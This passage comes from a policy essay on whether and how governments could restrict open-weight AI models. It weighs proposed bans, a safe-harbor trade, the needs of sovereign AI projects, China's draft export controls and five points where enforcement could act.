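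MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, and that governments have improved public safety by banning guns anyway. Laws against copyright infringement and child abuse images also remain in force despite widespread evasion. He also doubts that evasion would be so easy. Most people would have to get a dangerous model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. People would look for a banned model on the dark web, as they do for stolen credit cards.

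The ghost-gun evidence gives this argument some support, since few people seem to have replaced kits with printers. But the argument's strength depends on the harm the law is trying to prevent. Gun violence involves many people who each do a limited amount of damage, so a rule that discourages half of them could save many lives. A rule that discouraged half of the people who use AI to commit fraud could likewise prevent much of the damage. A rule that discourages 99 out of 100 people who want to start a pandemic, however, still leaves the one most willing to spend a week looking for the file, and he needs only one copy.

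A ban could still help prevent catastrophic harm, because even a determined attacker may lack the skill to find a working copy or the hardware to run it. But enforcement after publication protects people best against less serious dangers, while supporters of a ban mostly talk about the worst ones.

MacCarthy is less convincing when he compares open and closed models. He notes that people can also remove safety features from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and concludes that the risk of removal is no reason to leave safety features out. That is true, but the publisher of an open model can't close the account of someone it catches removing them, as a company that runs a closed model can.

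Other critics of a ban focus on the harm it would do to lawful users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models with the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. It also points out that the maker of a closed model will build only a few versions of the software around it, while anyone can build such software for an open model. The Atlantic Council's alternative is "Regulate conduct, not code". Both object mainly to bans based on a model's country of origin, so their objections have less force against MacCarthy's proposal, which would apply the same test to American and Chinese models.

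### A trade with the AI companies

The Manhattan Institute would offer developers an incentive rather than threaten them. Its "safe harbor" would protect them from antitrust law. American AI companies want this protection so they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of collusion. In return, a company that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

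This would make enforcement easier in one respect, because companies would volunteer for the evaluations. A model that failed would stay closed, so nobody would have to track down copies of it. Customers would also have a regular supply of American models, which the institute thinks would reduce their reliance on Chinese ones. But the bargain wouldn't affect developers that don't need American antitrust protection, and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

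### What other countries would lose

Restrictions by Washington or Beijing would affect many governments that had no say in them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and two colleagues compiled an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of those colleagues, reports that 50 of the projects involve language models and that 40 of these disclose how they were built. Nineteen of those 40 started from an existing open-weight model, and four more combined that approach with training from scratch.

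These countries want weights of their own because of cost and because they worry that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. In a February article for Lawfare (2026), the think tank wrote that many governments are hedging against that possibility. Four months later, Commerce's order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere, which can only have strengthened the worry.

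A government in this position benefits because nobody can recall published weights, so no foreign official can take away its copy. A rule against new releases would leave the government with a model that still works but grows steadily more out of date.

### China's choice

American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can. He infers that Beijing did not consider the release of Kimi K3 or its predecessors an unacceptable risk.

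Beijing had good reasons to allow those releases. According to Cheung and Wang, the founder of DeepSeek told investors in May that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also wins customers who would not trust a Chinese company's servers. A manager at Z.ai said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API", meaning a connection to a model on the company's computers.

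Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind, as could a demonstration that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Even then, officials might order developers to filter their training data instead of stopping releases. And because Chinese models trail American ones by some months, officials may expect the Americans to run into any disaster first, leaving China time to react. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches its internet closely.

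That last calculation is risky because it protects China only if the danger appears in an American model before a Chinese developer publishes one with the same ability. Even then, several months is a short time to notice a problem, agree on its cause and write a rule.

There were already signs of change when Webster wrote in August. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Chinese legal scholars were also proposing a tiered system. Under a version Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May, developers would register ordinary open models with the government, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models bearing directly on national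 security would in principle stay closed.

On October 16 the Chinese government published a draft list of export controls. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies could still export technology in the draft's "restricted" category if they followed the rules.

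AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not access through an API. This is nearly the reverse of American practice in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to models on Anthropic's computers under rules that do not apply to published weights. The Chinese approach fits the enforcement problem better, because a company can cut off an API customer but can't withdraw a file that others have copied. Its effect depends on the final text and on how many of the models that developers want to publish contain restricted technology.

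MacCarthy and Amodei think the United States and China could cooperate on a few shared dangers, such as biological weapons. MacCarthy adds that the United States weakens its position by leaving open models out of its own safety review, because if it included them, it could demand that any model pass the review before entering the American market.

### Where a rule could act

A government could enforce a parts rule for weights at five points between the developer and the person who misuses the model. No government has tried most of these rules, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

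| Point | Reach | Cost to lawful users | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Every later copy, if the developer is within the government's reach | Low for models that pass, high if a useful model fails by mistake | Hard for a large domestic company, easy for one abroad |
| Hosting sites | Most ordinary users | Moderate, and higher if sites remove harmless derivatives | Fairly easy for a determined person |
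| Large computing providers | People who run the biggest models on rented servers | Moderate, mainly in lost privacy | Hard for beginners, easier for people with their own hardware |
| Sellers of tooling | Businesses that sell software for attacks | Low, if the rule leaves general software alone | Easy, because much agent software is free |
| Users | Anyone the police can identify and arrest | Low | Depends on how well the user hides and where he lives |

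A rule that acts before release has a great advantage, because nobody outside the company has a copy yet. Few companies can train a leading model, so a regulator would have few to watch. The danger is that a faulty test passes a model it should have failed. If that model is open, it "proliferates globally", as The Wire China puts it, and cannot be recalled, whereas a model that fails by mistake can be tested again.

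Stout would act even earlier, at the companies that run closed models. He argues they are best placed to stop distillation because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This supports Stout's view of where the problem is, but also suggests that distillation is hard to spot in time. Better security would slow developers who copy closed models, but it would not affect those who can build a dangerous model themselves.

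Hosting sites are the closest equivalent to gun dealers. There are few large ones, they have legal departments, and they already remove some illegal files. A rule for these sites would work much as the kit rule did, by making a product harder to get without eliminating it. It would be most effective for very large models, which are awkward to share privately, and least effective for small ones that fit on a memory stick. Sites would also need a clear list of banned models, or they would delete anything doubtful to protect themselves.

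Cloud companies could check who rents their biggest servers, and Khawam has proposed export controls at chokepoints of this kind. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which few criminals own. But a person attacking one target doesn't need full capacity, and compressed versions run on much cheaper machines. Customers can also rent servers elsewhere, as allegedly happened in Thailand. Checking identities is a fairly modest burden, but inspecting what customers run would be a much heavier one, since hospitals and banks choose open weights partly so that nobody else can see their data.

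A rule on tooling would most closely resemble the kit rule, because it would apply to a business that sells a package for a prohibited purpose. It would cover someone who advertises a ready-made hacking system, but it would do little to stop a skilled attacker, who can use agent software that is free to anyone. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss also suggested that better tooling added little to what the weights could already do.

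Punishing users burdens lawful users least, and it is what the Atlantic Council's slogan amounts to. Merely possessing a system built for attacks could be a crime, as possessing a destructive device is. Police could then act before an attack if they found the system, but it would be hard to find. A bomb maker has to buy explosives and keep them somewhere, and a neighbour or shopkeeper may notice. A person running a model on his own computer gives nobody a reason to look until he attacks something. Even then, there may be little reason to look if he lives in a country that won't extradite him.
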